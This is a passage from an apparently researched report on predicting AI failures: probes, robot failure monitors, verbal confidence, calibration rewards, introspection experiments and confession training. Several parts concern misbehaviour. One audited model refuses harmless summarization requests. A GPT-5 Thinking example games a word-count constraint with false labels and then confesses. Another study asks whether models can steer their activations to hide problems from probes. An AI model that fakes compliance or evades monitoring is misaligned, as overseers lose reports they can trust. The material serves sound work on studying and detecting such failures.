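The probe missed some confident errors. In one pair, the second photograph was an extreme zoom. VGGT was more confident about this pair than about 92% of the others, yet its typical error was 115 pixels. The probe predicted a 17% chance of failure.

To test whether the probe transfers, the researchers applied it to other photographs without retraining it. They looked for large rotation errors, in which VGGT got a camera's direction wrong by more than 15 degrees. On pictures of famous landmarks, the probe detected these errors with an AUROC of 0.975, compared with 0.906 for VGGT's confidence. Both numbers are uncertain because there were only 22 such errors in 1,262 pairs. In another sample of landmark pairs, VGGT's confidence was better at detecting rotation errors above 5 degrees, with an AUROC of 0.912 compared with 0.815 for the probe.

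On indoor photographs, the probe predicted rotation errors fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.795 compared with 0.587 for confidence. But it failed on the most common kind of indoor error. When two cameras are only a few centimetres apart, VGGT often gets the direction from one to the other wrong. These errors made up nearly all failures of more than 15 degrees, and on those failures the probe's AUROC was 0.442, worse than chance. A new probe trained on indoor failures reached 0.910.

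The features therefore contained signs of both kinds of failure, but the first probe had learned to detect only one. Its scores for these pairs tended to be slightly lower for failures than for successes, so they gave no sign that the probe was unreliable there. The original 97 categories covered a wide range of scenes, but the researchers did not test the probe on a new kind of error until they changed the dataset.

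Reducing failures is sometimes a better use of effort than predicting them. A specialized system for matching photographs did so much better than VGGT on the difficult pairs that using the probe to choose between the two brought almost no gain over always using the specialized system. Giving VGGT sixteen photographs instead of two also reduced the share of the same landmark pairs with rotation errors above 5 degrees from 3.6% to 0.3%. The probe was no longer clearly better than VGGT's confidence at detecting the few errors that remained.

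### Robots and unfamiliar tasks

A failure predictor for a general-purpose robot must also work on tasks it wasn't trained on, because users will ask for tasks that no failure log covers. Many of these robots run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and output movements. *SAFE* (2025) describes a failure predictor for these models that learns from successful and failed attempts at many tasks. It uses the model's internal features, which may show similar signs of trouble across tasks. On tasks it had not trained on, in simulation and on real robots, the predictor had the best trade-off between accuracy and speed of detection among the methods compared.

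At each moment $t$, a small network turns the robot model's features into a risk score $r_t$. The system raises an alarm when

$$r_t>\delta_t,\qquad \delta_t=\mu_t+q_\alpha$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the typical score at that moment in successful runs, and $q_\alpha$ is a margin calculated using conformal prediction. If engineers set $\alpha$ to 10%, at most about one successful run in ten should set off a false alarm. This holds only if the new runs resemble the ones they used to set the threshold.

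*SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when they don't. It changed the scene or the instruction, for example by adding objects or rewording the request. As a remedy, it proposed letting the robot attempt tasks under such changes in advance and using these attempts both to train the predictor and to set its threshold. The next table gives F1, which weighs precision and recall equally, averaged over nine settings of $\alpha$. OpenVLA, π0 and π0-FAST are robot models.

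| Robot model and setting | Alarm on every run | SAFE | SAFECAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.53 | 0.71 | 0.75 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| π0, real robot | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| π0-FAST, real robot | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.81 |

SAFECAST beat SAFE in all four settings, but on the real robot with π0, both had a lower F1 than an alarm on every run (first column). Such an alarm is useless because the robot would never finish anything, but its F1 is high when most runs fail, since it catches every failure and most of its alarms are right. The result suggests that both predictors missed many failures at these thresholds. With $\alpha$ at 10%, SAFE's F1 on this robot was only 0.17, and SAFECAST's was 0.30.

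When Rajaprakash and colleagues added changes in lighting, table texture and other features to the training runs, the predictor generally did worse than when they added only extra objects and reworded instructions. A predictor that trained on simulated runs and used real ones only to set its threshold had an F1 of 0.52 on the real robot, compared with 0.48 for one that used only the smaller set of real runs. The researchers warn that performance may still drop under changes that their prepared runs don't cover.

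Other robot studies also found transfer difficult. In *ReAP* (2026), researchers trained several failure monitors on seven simulated tasks and tested them on three new ones. The monitors all performed about equally well on the new tasks, even though the researchers had used runs of those tasks to set the alarm thresholds. This suggests that a monitor's advantage on familiar tasks may not carry over to new ones.

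*ActProbe* (2026) describes a failure predictor whose only input is the movements that the robot model outputs. These can show hesitation or drift before anything visibly goes wrong. On unseen tasks, the predictor's AUROC for early detection was 9% higher than that of the methods it was compared with.

Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *VoxelSBFL*, used an even simpler input, the positions of the robot's hand. They divided the space around the robot into small cubes and scored each cube by how strongly visits to it went with failure. One of the formulas they tested compares two shares:

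$$\text{suspicion}=\frac{\text{share of failed runs that visit}}{\text{share of failed runs that visit}+\text{share of successful runs that visit}}$$

If 30% of failed runs and 10% of successful runs pass through a cube, its suspicion is 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75. A run's risk depends on the most suspicious cube it visits. Across 96,000 simulated attempts to pick up objects, the best formulas reached an AUROC of 0.704, compared with 0.655 for the best measure of unstable motion. Engineers can also see on the map where failures concentrate, which a probe doesn't show. But the map performed worse when the researchers applied it to a second task, moving one object near another, which is unsurprising because a place that is risky for one task may be harmless for another.

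### Detecting failures without examples of them

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, object to relying on recorded failures at all. Collecting them from robots can be expensive and dangerous, and the collection may not include the failures that occur in new conditions. Their alternative makes four copies of a robot model, adds small random changes to each copy's weights, and measures how much the original and the copies differ in the movements they propose. It needs successful runs to set the alarm threshold, but no failures.

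In a test on 6,000 simulated runs with 12 kinds of changed conditions, the method had an average AUROC of 0.866, the highest of five methods, none of which had trained on failures. In one failure the method caught, the robot picked up a bowl correctly but put it down where the plate had stood during training. The disagreement crossed the threshold before the robot made the mistake, so altered copies can sometimes reveal a memorized habit.

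However, the results varied widely. AUROC was 0.961 on one set of tasks with moved objects and 0.640 on another, in which the robot failed on 79% of runs. On a real robot that had practised with a green cup and then had to handle a black one, the method scored 0.862. A simpler detector, which measured only how unfamiliar the robot model's features were, scored 0.948, although this test covered only 50 runs of a single task.

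Lee and Har did not include a predictor like SAFE in their comparison, so their results don't show which approach handles new failures better. Engineers can at least retrain a failure predictor as they record new kinds of failure, which worked for the indoor photographs.

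## Asking a model how sure it is

Developers can ask a language model how likely its answer is to be right, without first collecting the log of failures that a failure predictor needs. Researchers call the confidence level that a model states in its output "verbal confidence". Pesaranghader and Li (2026), in *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models*, suggest a follow-up question such as "how confident are you that the above statement is factually correct?", with a scale from 0 to 1. If a bank's chatbot rated its claim about interest rates at 0.65, the bank could check the claim before a customer saw it. Developers can use this method even when they can't see the token probabilities. But the model writes the number as it writes any other text, so the number may not match how often the model is right.

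*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) introduced two other methods. In one, called P(True), the researchers show the model a question and an answer the model proposed, ask whether the answer is "(A) True" or "(B) False", and record the probability it gives to "(A)".

P(IK), the probability that "I know", predicts from the question alone whether the model will answer correctly, so it can flag likely failures before the model answers. The researchers sampled 30 answers to each training question and used the fraction that were right as the target. If 20 were right, the target was 20/30, or 0.67. They then added a small output layer and trained the whole model to predict these targets.

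The target measures whether the model answers correctly, which doesn't always require knowledge. A model asked for a composite number can pick a random number from 1 to 100 and be right about 75% of the time, whether or not it has learned what "composite" means. P(IK) may also partly measure how hard a question is for any model.

### How well self-evaluation works

Kadavath and colleagues tested models with up to 52 billion parameters. Without examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50%. Adding examples mainly improved calibration and did less to help P(True) rank right answers above wrong ones. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, especially when the answers were short. The largest model's answers with a P(True) above 50% were much more likely to be right than its answers overall.

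Models of every size were worse at judging their own answers than at judging answers from smaller models. The researchers suggest that a model's own answers may be borderline cases for it, or that it may be overconfident about them. Either would limit P(True)'s usefulness for catching errors, because the model judging an error has already treated it as plausible enough to write.

The researchers tested how well P(IK) training on trivia carried over to other tasks. The table gives the largest model's AUROC after training on trivia alone and after training on the first four tasks listed.

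| Task | Trained on trivia | Trained on four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Story completion | 0.606 | 0.853 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| School mathematics problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

The ranking partly carried over to new tasks, but calibration was often poor. After training on trivia alone, P(IK) was mostly too low on other tasks, which would cause unnecessary reviews. After training on four tasks, it was too high on the school mathematics problems, which neither version had trained on, so some wrong answers would go unreviewed.

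Later results are mixed, and *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) reviews several of them. Tian and colleagues (2023) found that models trained on human feedback were better calibrated in their stated confidence than in their token probabilities. Xiong and colleagues (2024) found that stated confidence was still too high. Models that reason at length before answering are also overconfident. Mei and colleagues (2025) found that deeper reasoning can make this worse, although asking the model to examine its own reasoning sometimes helps.

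### An audit of Apple's on-device model

Verbal confidence can also contain no information. *Confidently Wrong, Silently So* (Pandey, Pandey and Raghu, 2026) audits the roughly 3-billion-parameter model that Apple lets outside developers build into their apps. The model runs on the user's device, usually with nobody checking its output.

On factual questions, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but only about 29% of its answers were right. The AUROC was 0.47, slightly worse than chance. No threshold can make this score useful, because the model states nearly the same confidence for every answer. Three other small models, from Google, Meta and Mistral, did little better, with AUROCs between 0.47 and 0.52.

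The researchers then tested whether a user could spot the errors by other means. They took 3,019 short answers with a stated confidence of at least 80%, of which 858 were right, and measured 15 features that a reader can see, such as length, readability, hedging words and the stated confidence. A classifier trained on all 15 separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.55, and a more flexible classifier reached 0.57. The errors of Apple's model were about as hard to detect as those of Google's Gemma, for which the figure was 0.54, although the paper describes Apple's as the hardest to detect of any model tested.

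The model also answered confidently 69% of the time on 110 questions with false premises, such as questions about things that don't exist. The other models did so 7% to 26% of the time. Yet it refused 18% of harmless requests to summarize a text, while the others refused none. Making the model more cautious overall would therefore reduce the confident answers to false premises but probably increase the needless refusals.

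Asking the same question several times worked much better. The researchers sampled five answers and had the system abstain when they disagreed too much, using a threshold tuned on separate questions. On 76 false-premise questions, confident answers fell from 75.0% to 2.6%. Abstaining is always correct on such questions, so this result doesn't show what the rule costs. The cost appears in a test on 103 ordinary factual questions, where the published percentages correspond to these counts:

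| | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer, always accepted | 44 | 59 | 0 |
| Five samples, abstaining on disagreement | 24 | 5 | 74 |

With the rule, the system answered 28.2% of the questions, and 82.8% of those answers were right. The rule removed 54 of the 59 errors, but also 20 of the 44 right answers. It requires five times as much generation, which takes time and battery power on a phone, but a developer could use it only for important questions.

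The rule can't catch self-consistent errors, which a model repeats in every sample, but most of this small model's errors varied enough to be caught. The remaining five passed the agreement test, and the model's confidence in them was the same as in its other answers. The rule probably works especially well on false-premise questions, because they have no right answer to learn and often no common wrong one, so the model may make up a different answer each time.

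The share of errors caught could be lower for a larger model, because a larger proportion of its errors tend to be self-consistent. The audit also covers only one model and does not record which version of the software it tested.

### How often leading models guess

A model can also express doubt by declining to answer, and the leading models differ greatly in how often they do so. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a test from a company that compares AI models, measures this with factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. There are 3,000 of them, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, and they come without answer options. The company defines a "hallucination rate":

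$$\text{hallucination rate}=\frac{\text{wrong}}{\text{wrong}+\text{partly right}+\text{not attempted}}$$

The rate excludes questions the model answered correctly, so it measures how often the model guesses wrongly when it doesn't give the right answer. In October, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave rates of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gave 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol. Shortly before, OpenAI's rate had dropped from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra on an earlier version of the test (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

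The company also publishes a net score, which is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. From the published figures we can work out roughly how each model's answers divide:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% |
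| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | about 57% |

Claude Fable 5.2 has a higher hallucination rate than Claude Opus 5.5, but its answers are more reliable. If we leave out partly right answers, about 13% of Fable's answers are wrong, compared with 21% of Opus's. Fable's hallucination rate is higher because it answers more questions correctly, and the rate's denominator excludes those questions. Gemini 4 Argon's answers are the most reliable in the table, with about 4% wrong, but it answers only 48% of the questions correctly.

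The hallucination rate doesn't measure calibration, because the test doesn't ask for a confidence level. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of being right on each of 100 questions, says so every time, and answers them all. It is perfectly calibrated, but its 40 errors give it a hallucination rate of 100%. Artificial Analysis (2025) gives one point for a right answer and takes one away for a wrong one, so the model's net score is 20, compared with zero if it had abstained on every question.

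A low rate doesn't require much knowledge either, since a model that never answers scores 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has one of the lowest rates, at 8%. The rate also depends on settings. Gemini 4 Carbon scores 4% at medium reasoning effort and 11% at high.

### Why honesty can earn the best score

Developers can train a model to state better confidence levels. One way is to collect its past answers, label each as right or wrong, and train it to predict the labels, as Kadavath and colleagues did for P(IK). *ConfTuner* (2025) uses such labels to train the stated number itself, by adjusting the probabilities the model gives to the possible confidence levels.

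This training works only if the model gets its best score by stating its true chance of being right. The Brier score has that property. It is the squared distance between the stated confidence $q$ and the outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. If the true chance is $p$, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2=(q-p)^2+p(1-p)$$

The model can't change the last term by stating a different number, and $(q-p)^2$ is zero only when $q=p$. If the true chance is 70%, stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.21, while stating 50% gives 0.25 and stating 99% gives 0.29. Statisticians call a score that rewards honesty this way a proper scoring rule.

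The absolute difference between a model's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the answer is right, 0 if it is wrong) is not a proper scoring rule. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, stating 70% gives an expected difference of 0.42 and stating 100% gives 0.30, so a model trained to minimize this difference would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

Reinforcement learning has the model write answers and makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. The usual reward for reasoning is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, whatever confidence the model states. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) predicts that this will make models overconfident. A reward based only on the Brier score has a different flaw, because a model can get a perfect score by giving a certainly wrong answer with 0% confidence.

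Damani and colleagues therefore combine the two. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R=c-(q-c)^2$$

If a model reports its true chance $p$ of being right, its expected score is $p-p(1-p)=p^2$. An answer with a 70% chance of being right scores 0.49 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer scores at most 0. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance.

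This doesn't work with every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic score, for instance, penalizes a wrong answer by $-\ln(1-q)$, which has no upper limit. An answer with a 50% chance of being right would earn $0.5-0.69=-0.19$ on average, so the model would score higher by deliberately answering wrong.

*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) arrives at the same reward by averaging over possible review thresholds. Suppose a system accepts an answer only if the stated confidence is at least $t$. A right answer then earns $1-t$, a wrong one costs $t$, and abstaining earns nothing. If every threshold from 0 to 1 is equally likely, twice the average payoff is

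$$2\int_0^q (c-t)\,dt=2cq-q^2=c-(q-c)^2$$

Developers who choose their threshold later can therefore use a model trained with this reward. But extreme thresholds have little influence on the average. Stating 99.9% when the true chance is 99.5% lowers the expected reward by only 0.000016, although the difference matters greatly when an error is 1,000 times as bad as a review.

*Narrow Decision Models* recommends reinforcement learning when developers see only the outcome of the action taken. For example, if a system sends a message to the wrong department, they learn that the choice was wrong but not which department was right. When developers know the right answer, reinforcement learning isn't necessary, because training directly on the scoring rule reaches the same optimum with less random noise.

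Developers who can't retrain a model could use *REHEARSE* (2025), which gives the model practice questions, scores its confidence, and puts a summary of the results in the prompt. One wrong answer at 99% confidence lowers the score by 187 points, so overconfidence is obvious in the summary. *RL-ARC* (2026) requires training, and uses the confidence the model states during its reasoning as well as at the end.

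None of these methods helps with a misconception that the model can't distinguish from facts it gets right. If 95% of the answers it can't tell apart are right, the model gets the best score by stating 95% confidence in each of them, including the wrong ones.

### Trained confidence on new subjects

Damani and colleagues used their reward to train Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two thirds of these questions. They tested the trained model on more HotpotQA questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy.

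| Method | HotpotQA: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error | New datasets: accuracy | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Right-or-wrong reward, stated confidence | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Same model, token probability of the answer | 63.0% | 0.72 | 0.36 | 53.9% | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Same model, separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.58 | 0.24 |
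| Reward with Brier score | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The right-or-wrong reward made the model much more accurate on HotpotQA, but its stated confidence no longer separated right answers from wrong ones at all. Adding the Brier score fixed most of this problem with almost no loss of accuracy. But token probability ranked the HotpotQA answers slightly better, so a team that only needs to rank answers to questions like those in training might not need the extra training.

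On new subjects, the combined reward did best, but its calibration error rose from 0.03 to 0.21. A threshold chosen on HotpotQA could therefore let through far more errors than planned. The separate classifier, which predicts the first model's failures, also became much less reliable.

The researchers suggest that the combined reward carries over better to new subjects partly because the model writes out its doubts before it states a number. When they told the model to skip that step, its calibration error on new subjects rose to 0.26, still well below the 0.46 from right-or-wrong training. Asking the model trained with the right-or-wrong reward to write out its doubts lowered its error only to 0.39, so most of the benefit came from the reward.

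The gains were smaller when the researchers trained on mathematics. On new subjects, the model had a calibration error of 0.25 and an AUROC of 0.60. Showing it 500 worked examples of uncertainty analysis before the reinforcement learning improved these figures to 0.18 and 0.66, but accuracy on new subjects fell from 50.9% to 43.8%. All these results come from one small model, and leading models may behave differently.

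Damani and colleagues also describe a check that needs no answer key. They sample several answers to a question that has only one right answer, average the model's confidence in each different answer, and add up the averages. If a model gives 80% to the year 1848 in one sample and 70% to 1849 in another, the total is 150%, so at least one number is too high. On HotpotQA, the totals were close to 100% after training with the combined reward. On new subjects, they were often higher, though less so than after right-or-wrong training. The check can't detect an error that the model repeats in every sample, because a single answer never brings the total above 100%.

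## Whether models can introspect, and what trained confessions catch

A self-report is any statement a model makes about its own knowledge, states or conduct, such as its stated confidence. Developers can also ask a language model whether it followed its instructions or took a shortcut. The replies would be most useful as a safety check if they drew on information inside the model that an outside checker can't see, and research on introspection tests whether they do.

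### Privileged access

People know whether they are hungry without watching their own behaviour, while others have to infer it from their faces or what they say. Philosophers call this advantage privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki et al., 2026) applies the idea to language models. A model has privileged access to a fact if it can get the fact from its internal states, but an observer who sees only its input and output can't reliably work it out.

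An accurate self-report doesn't prove privileged access. Aoki and colleagues give the example of temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. One group of researchers found that a model could state its own temperature after writing a sentence. Another group found that the model usually reported a high temperature after writing a "crazy" sentence and a low one after writing a "factual" sentence, whatever the real setting. A different model that read the same text could infer the temperature just as well.

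To test whether a model can introspect, researchers compare its predictions of its own behaviour with another model's. If model A predicts its own behaviour better than model B can, even after B has trained on the same examples of A's behaviour, then A may be using internal information.

A self-report can be useful without privileged access. A model that rereads its answer and finds an arithmetic mistake has caught an error, even if any careful reader could have found it. Asking the model also takes little extra compute, because it already has the whole conversation as input and no second model has to run. But such a self-report relies on the same visible evidence as an outside judge, so if the judge misses a fluent wrong answer, the model will probably miss it too. We then have little reason to treat the self-report as an independent check.

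### Predicting one's own behaviour

The best-known positive result comes from *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), which asked models about the replies they would give to hypothetical prompts. For example, a model had to give the second character of the reply it would write if asked to complete a certain sentence. It had to answer at once, without writing out any reasoning. The researchers then gave it the prompt itself to see what it wrote.

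Before training, the models did about as well as always guessing the most common answer. The researchers then trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, and trained other models on as many examples of that model's behaviour. They tested all the models on kinds of prompt that had not appeared in training.

| Model to predict | Accuracy of its own predictions | Accuracy of the other model |
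|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 70B) |

Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model could, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data didn't close the gap either. GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

Binder and colleagues then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 replies from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The training data contained no hypothetical questions. On prompts where GPT-4o's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. If GPT-4o had memorized a description of itself, its predictions should have matched the old behaviour more often than the new.

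The researchers suggest that the models simulate themselves, working out the reply internally and then extracting the second character. This would explain why the models failed on longer outputs, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. The advantage also disappeared on a question closer to safety, whether a model would change its answer when a user asked "Are you sure?" Llama 70B predicted this about itself with 74.5% accuracy, and GPT-4o predicted it about Llama with 76.5%. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that the tasks have no practical use, since anyone can run the prompt to see what a model would write.

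Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, object that a model resembles itself more than it resembles any other model. It could therefore predict itself better than other models can, even without access to its own states, just as people can often guess what a sibling would say. A fair test would compare the model's predictions about itself with those of a nearly identical model, such as a copy trained from different random starting weights.

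One study tested 21 open models with 1.5 billion to 405 billion parameters on pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not. It measured each model's preference directly, by comparing the probabilities the model gave the two sentences, and also asked the model which sentence was better English. If models can introspect, a model's replies should match its own probabilities more closely than they match the probabilities of a near-identical model.

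Most models picked the right sentence with either method, but the correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. Once Song and colleagues accounted for how similar the models were, no model had an advantage in predicting itself. The result was the same when the models chose between two words to continue a text.

The two papers differ in that Binder and colleagues trained their models to predict themselves and did not test near-identical models as outside predictors. Self-simulation could reconcile the results, because a near-copy running the same computation would reach nearly the same reply and so might predict the original almost as well as the original predicts itself.

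### Predicting one's own errors

For a review system, the important question is whether a model can detect its own wrong answers. In *Generalized Correctness Models*, Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025) trained Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B to predict, from the question alone, whether Llama would answer an exam question correctly. Llama's predictions were right 77.6% of the time and Qwen's 78.2%. When the models also saw the answers, Qwen judged both models' answers more accurately than Llama did, probably because it could answer more of the questions correctly.

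A record of past answers helped predict a model's errors more than self-knowledge did. Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on the right and wrong answers of eight models. It predicted Llama3.1-8B's errors with an AUROC of 0.890, compared with 0.857 for a version trained only on Llama3.1-8B's record. For Gemma3-27B, the figures were 0.865 and 0.811. The version trained on all eight models had more examples to learn from, but the comparison still suggests that models' errors have a lot in common.

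Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (*Masked by Consensus*, 2026) suspected that such comparisons hide some privileged knowledge. They tested three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and pairs of these models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematics problems. An outside model that could predict only whether its own answers were correct would therefore usually be right about the other model's answers too.

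One study trained probes on each model's activations after it had read a question. On the full test sets, a probe on a model's own activations was mostly no better than a probe on another model's. The study then kept only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. On the factual questions in this subset, the probe on the model's own activations had an advantage of about 5%. This advantage grew in the later layers, which fits the idea that the model was retrieving facts from its own memory. In mathematics there was still no consistent advantage.

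So a model's activations seem to contain some private information about its factual errors, but the test found it only on questions that another model answered correctly. The two models' answers must differ on those questions, so comparing them would already have flagged a possible error. Ashuach and colleagues did not show that a model has private information about the errors it shares with other models, which a comparison can't reveal.

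### Injected concepts

Asking a model about its thoughts can't show whether it is introspecting or making up an answer, because it could draw on the many descriptions of thinking in its training text. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, therefore changed the internal states of Anthropic's Claude models and tested whether the models' reports about those states changed too.

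Lindsey obtained a pattern for a concept such as "dust" by recording a model's activations just before it answered "Tell me about dust" and subtracting the average for other words. In a new conversation, Lindsey told the model that a researcher might inject a thought and asked whether it detected one, adding the pattern to the activations while the model read the question and replied. A trial counted as a success only if the reply was coherent, reported an injection before mentioning the word, and named the right concept.

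Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 did best, with Opus 4.1 succeeding in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. The public versions of most models gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection, though by the rule of three their false-alarm rate could still be up to 3%.

Several controls rule out simple explanations. Injecting the pattern did not increase the number of "yes" answers to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" does not explain the results. To test whether the model claimed to detect a thought because this let it talk about the concept, Lindsey invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing. Opus 4.1 still succeeded in 18% of 50 trials.

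In most trials the model failed. In one, Lindsey injected "ocean", and the model denied any injected thought, then added that the ocean remained calm. When Lindsey didn't explain the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, it hinted at the concept in just 2 of 50 replies. Versions of the models trained to avoid refusals sometimes gave many false alarms.

Another experiment comes closer to testing whether a model can report on its own conduct. Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", into Opus 4.1's side of a conversation and asked whether it had meant to write it. The model said it was an accident. If Lindsey had also injected the "bread" pattern into its activations earlier, the model tended to accept the word as intended. Its answer therefore depended partly on its earlier activations as well as on the text, so altering those activations can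 produce a false report of intention.

Lindsey calls models' ability to introspect "highly unreliable" and warns that the experiments put models in an unnatural situation. At a 20% detection rate, a monitor would miss four out of five injections. Anthropic has since released stronger models, which may have a different detection rate.

### Whether simpler explanations are enough

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that experiments like these don't establish introspection in a strong sense. For that, a model must have privileged access to its own state, and its report must come from a representation of that state, such as "this answer was a guess". For example, a program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever its activations become unusually large could detect injections reliably without representing them as changes to itself.

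A simple detector like that might be good enough to catch failures. Whether the model has privileged access to its own internal states matters more, because that determines whether its report adds anything to an outside check. Singh and colleagues tested for such access using earlier experiments in which models learned from examples to predict labels that researchers had computed from the models' own activations.

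In one of these experiments, the labels came from a classifier that used the activations to separate ethical from unethical actions, so a model could predict them by judging the ethics of each sentence. Singh and colleagues shuffled the ethical labels before training the classifier, so that its output no longer followed the meaning of the sentences. The models' accuracy fell almost to that of always guessing the more common label. In other versions, a simple classifier that saw only the input's word representations, before the model's layers processed them, matched or beat the models. These experiments therefore don't show privileged access.

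Concept injection does meet that condition, because nothing in the text reveals the injection. But in Lindsey's experiment, every injection also put the model in an unusual state, so a general sensitivity to anything unusual would be enough to detect the injections. Singh and colleagues added "gaslight" trials, which leave the activations unchanged but open with text telling the model that it is obsessed with a concept and must always talk about it. The table shows how often three open models reported an injected thought when they could choose only between an injection and nothing.

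| Model | Nothing done | Concept injected | Obsessive text added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0% | 10.9% | 48.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6% | 35.8% | 32.9% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0% | 0% | 3.8% |

Gemma reported an injection more than four times as often when the researchers had only added text as when they had actually injected something. Without the last column, its results would look much like Claude's, with some detections and no false alarms. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B also reproduced Lindsey's pattern and labelled many of the trials with added text as injections.

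"Injected thought" was arguably the better of two bad options for those trials, so Singh and colleagues added a third option, a manipulated prompt. The models still couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart. With one wording of the question, Llama-3.1-70B labeled 40% of real injections as injections and 38% as manipulated prompts. It labeled only 17% of the trials with added text as injections, and 12% of the trials in which nothing had happened. This suggests that the model is somewhat sensitive to the difference, but not enough to rely on.

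The critique doesn't settle the matter for Claude, because outside researchers can't alter Claude's activations. The mechanisms may also differ, since Llama-3.1-70B detected injections best at layer 2, close to the input, whereas Opus 4.1 did best about two thirds of the way through the network. Lindsey had already acknowledged that the mechanism could be shallow and specialized, and that the paper doesn't directly demonstrate a representation of the model's own state. Singh and colleagues do not conclude that models can't introspect.

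*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) argues that models can detect that something is wrong but can't reliably name the injected concept, and often guess common words instead. A developer could use a model's report of this kind to flag a case for review, but not to identify what is wrong with it.

Singh and colleagues also describe what they consider the most carefully controlled positive result, by Plunkett and colleagues in 2025. Plunkett's team trained GPT-4o to choose between products such as condos for 100 imaginary people, using randomly chosen weights for each product's features. The training text never stated the weights. When asked how much each feature counted, GPT-4o gave answers that correlated at 0.54 with the weights behind its choices, compared with 0.10 for an untrained model's guesses. Further training on accurate self-reports raised the correlation to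 0.74 for new kinds of product. An outsider could also estimate the weights, but only by observing many choices, so asking the model saves work here.

If models could also control their internal states, they might be able to hide problems from probes that read those states. Aoki and colleagues tested this by having four open models repeat a fixed sentence 50 times. After each repetition, the model received an unexplained score from a probe on its activations and tried to raise it. The effects were small and inconsistent across models and datasets, which is reassuring for anyone relying on probes. However, the largest model had 70 billion parameters, and stronger ones may do better.

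### How confessions work

Developers can train self-reports directly, whether or not those reports depend on privileged access. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a method that adds a second output, called a confession, to the model's main answer. OpenAI tested the method on a version of GPT-5 Thinking.

1. The model answers the user as usual. A reward model scores the answer for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety.
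2. A system message then asks for a confession. The model lists the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts or difficult judgements.
3. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, which includes completeness and accuracy.
4. This score affects only the training of the confession. A model that cheated in its answer and admits it keeps whatever reward the answer earned, and earns more for the admission.

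The last step removes the usual reason to hide a shortcut. If admitting a shortcut lowered the reward for the answer, training would teach the model not to admit it.

In one example, a user asked for a chef's letter in which sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. The model had trouble counting, so it wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after each sentence, whether or not the count was right. In its confession, the model reported that it had not met the requirement.

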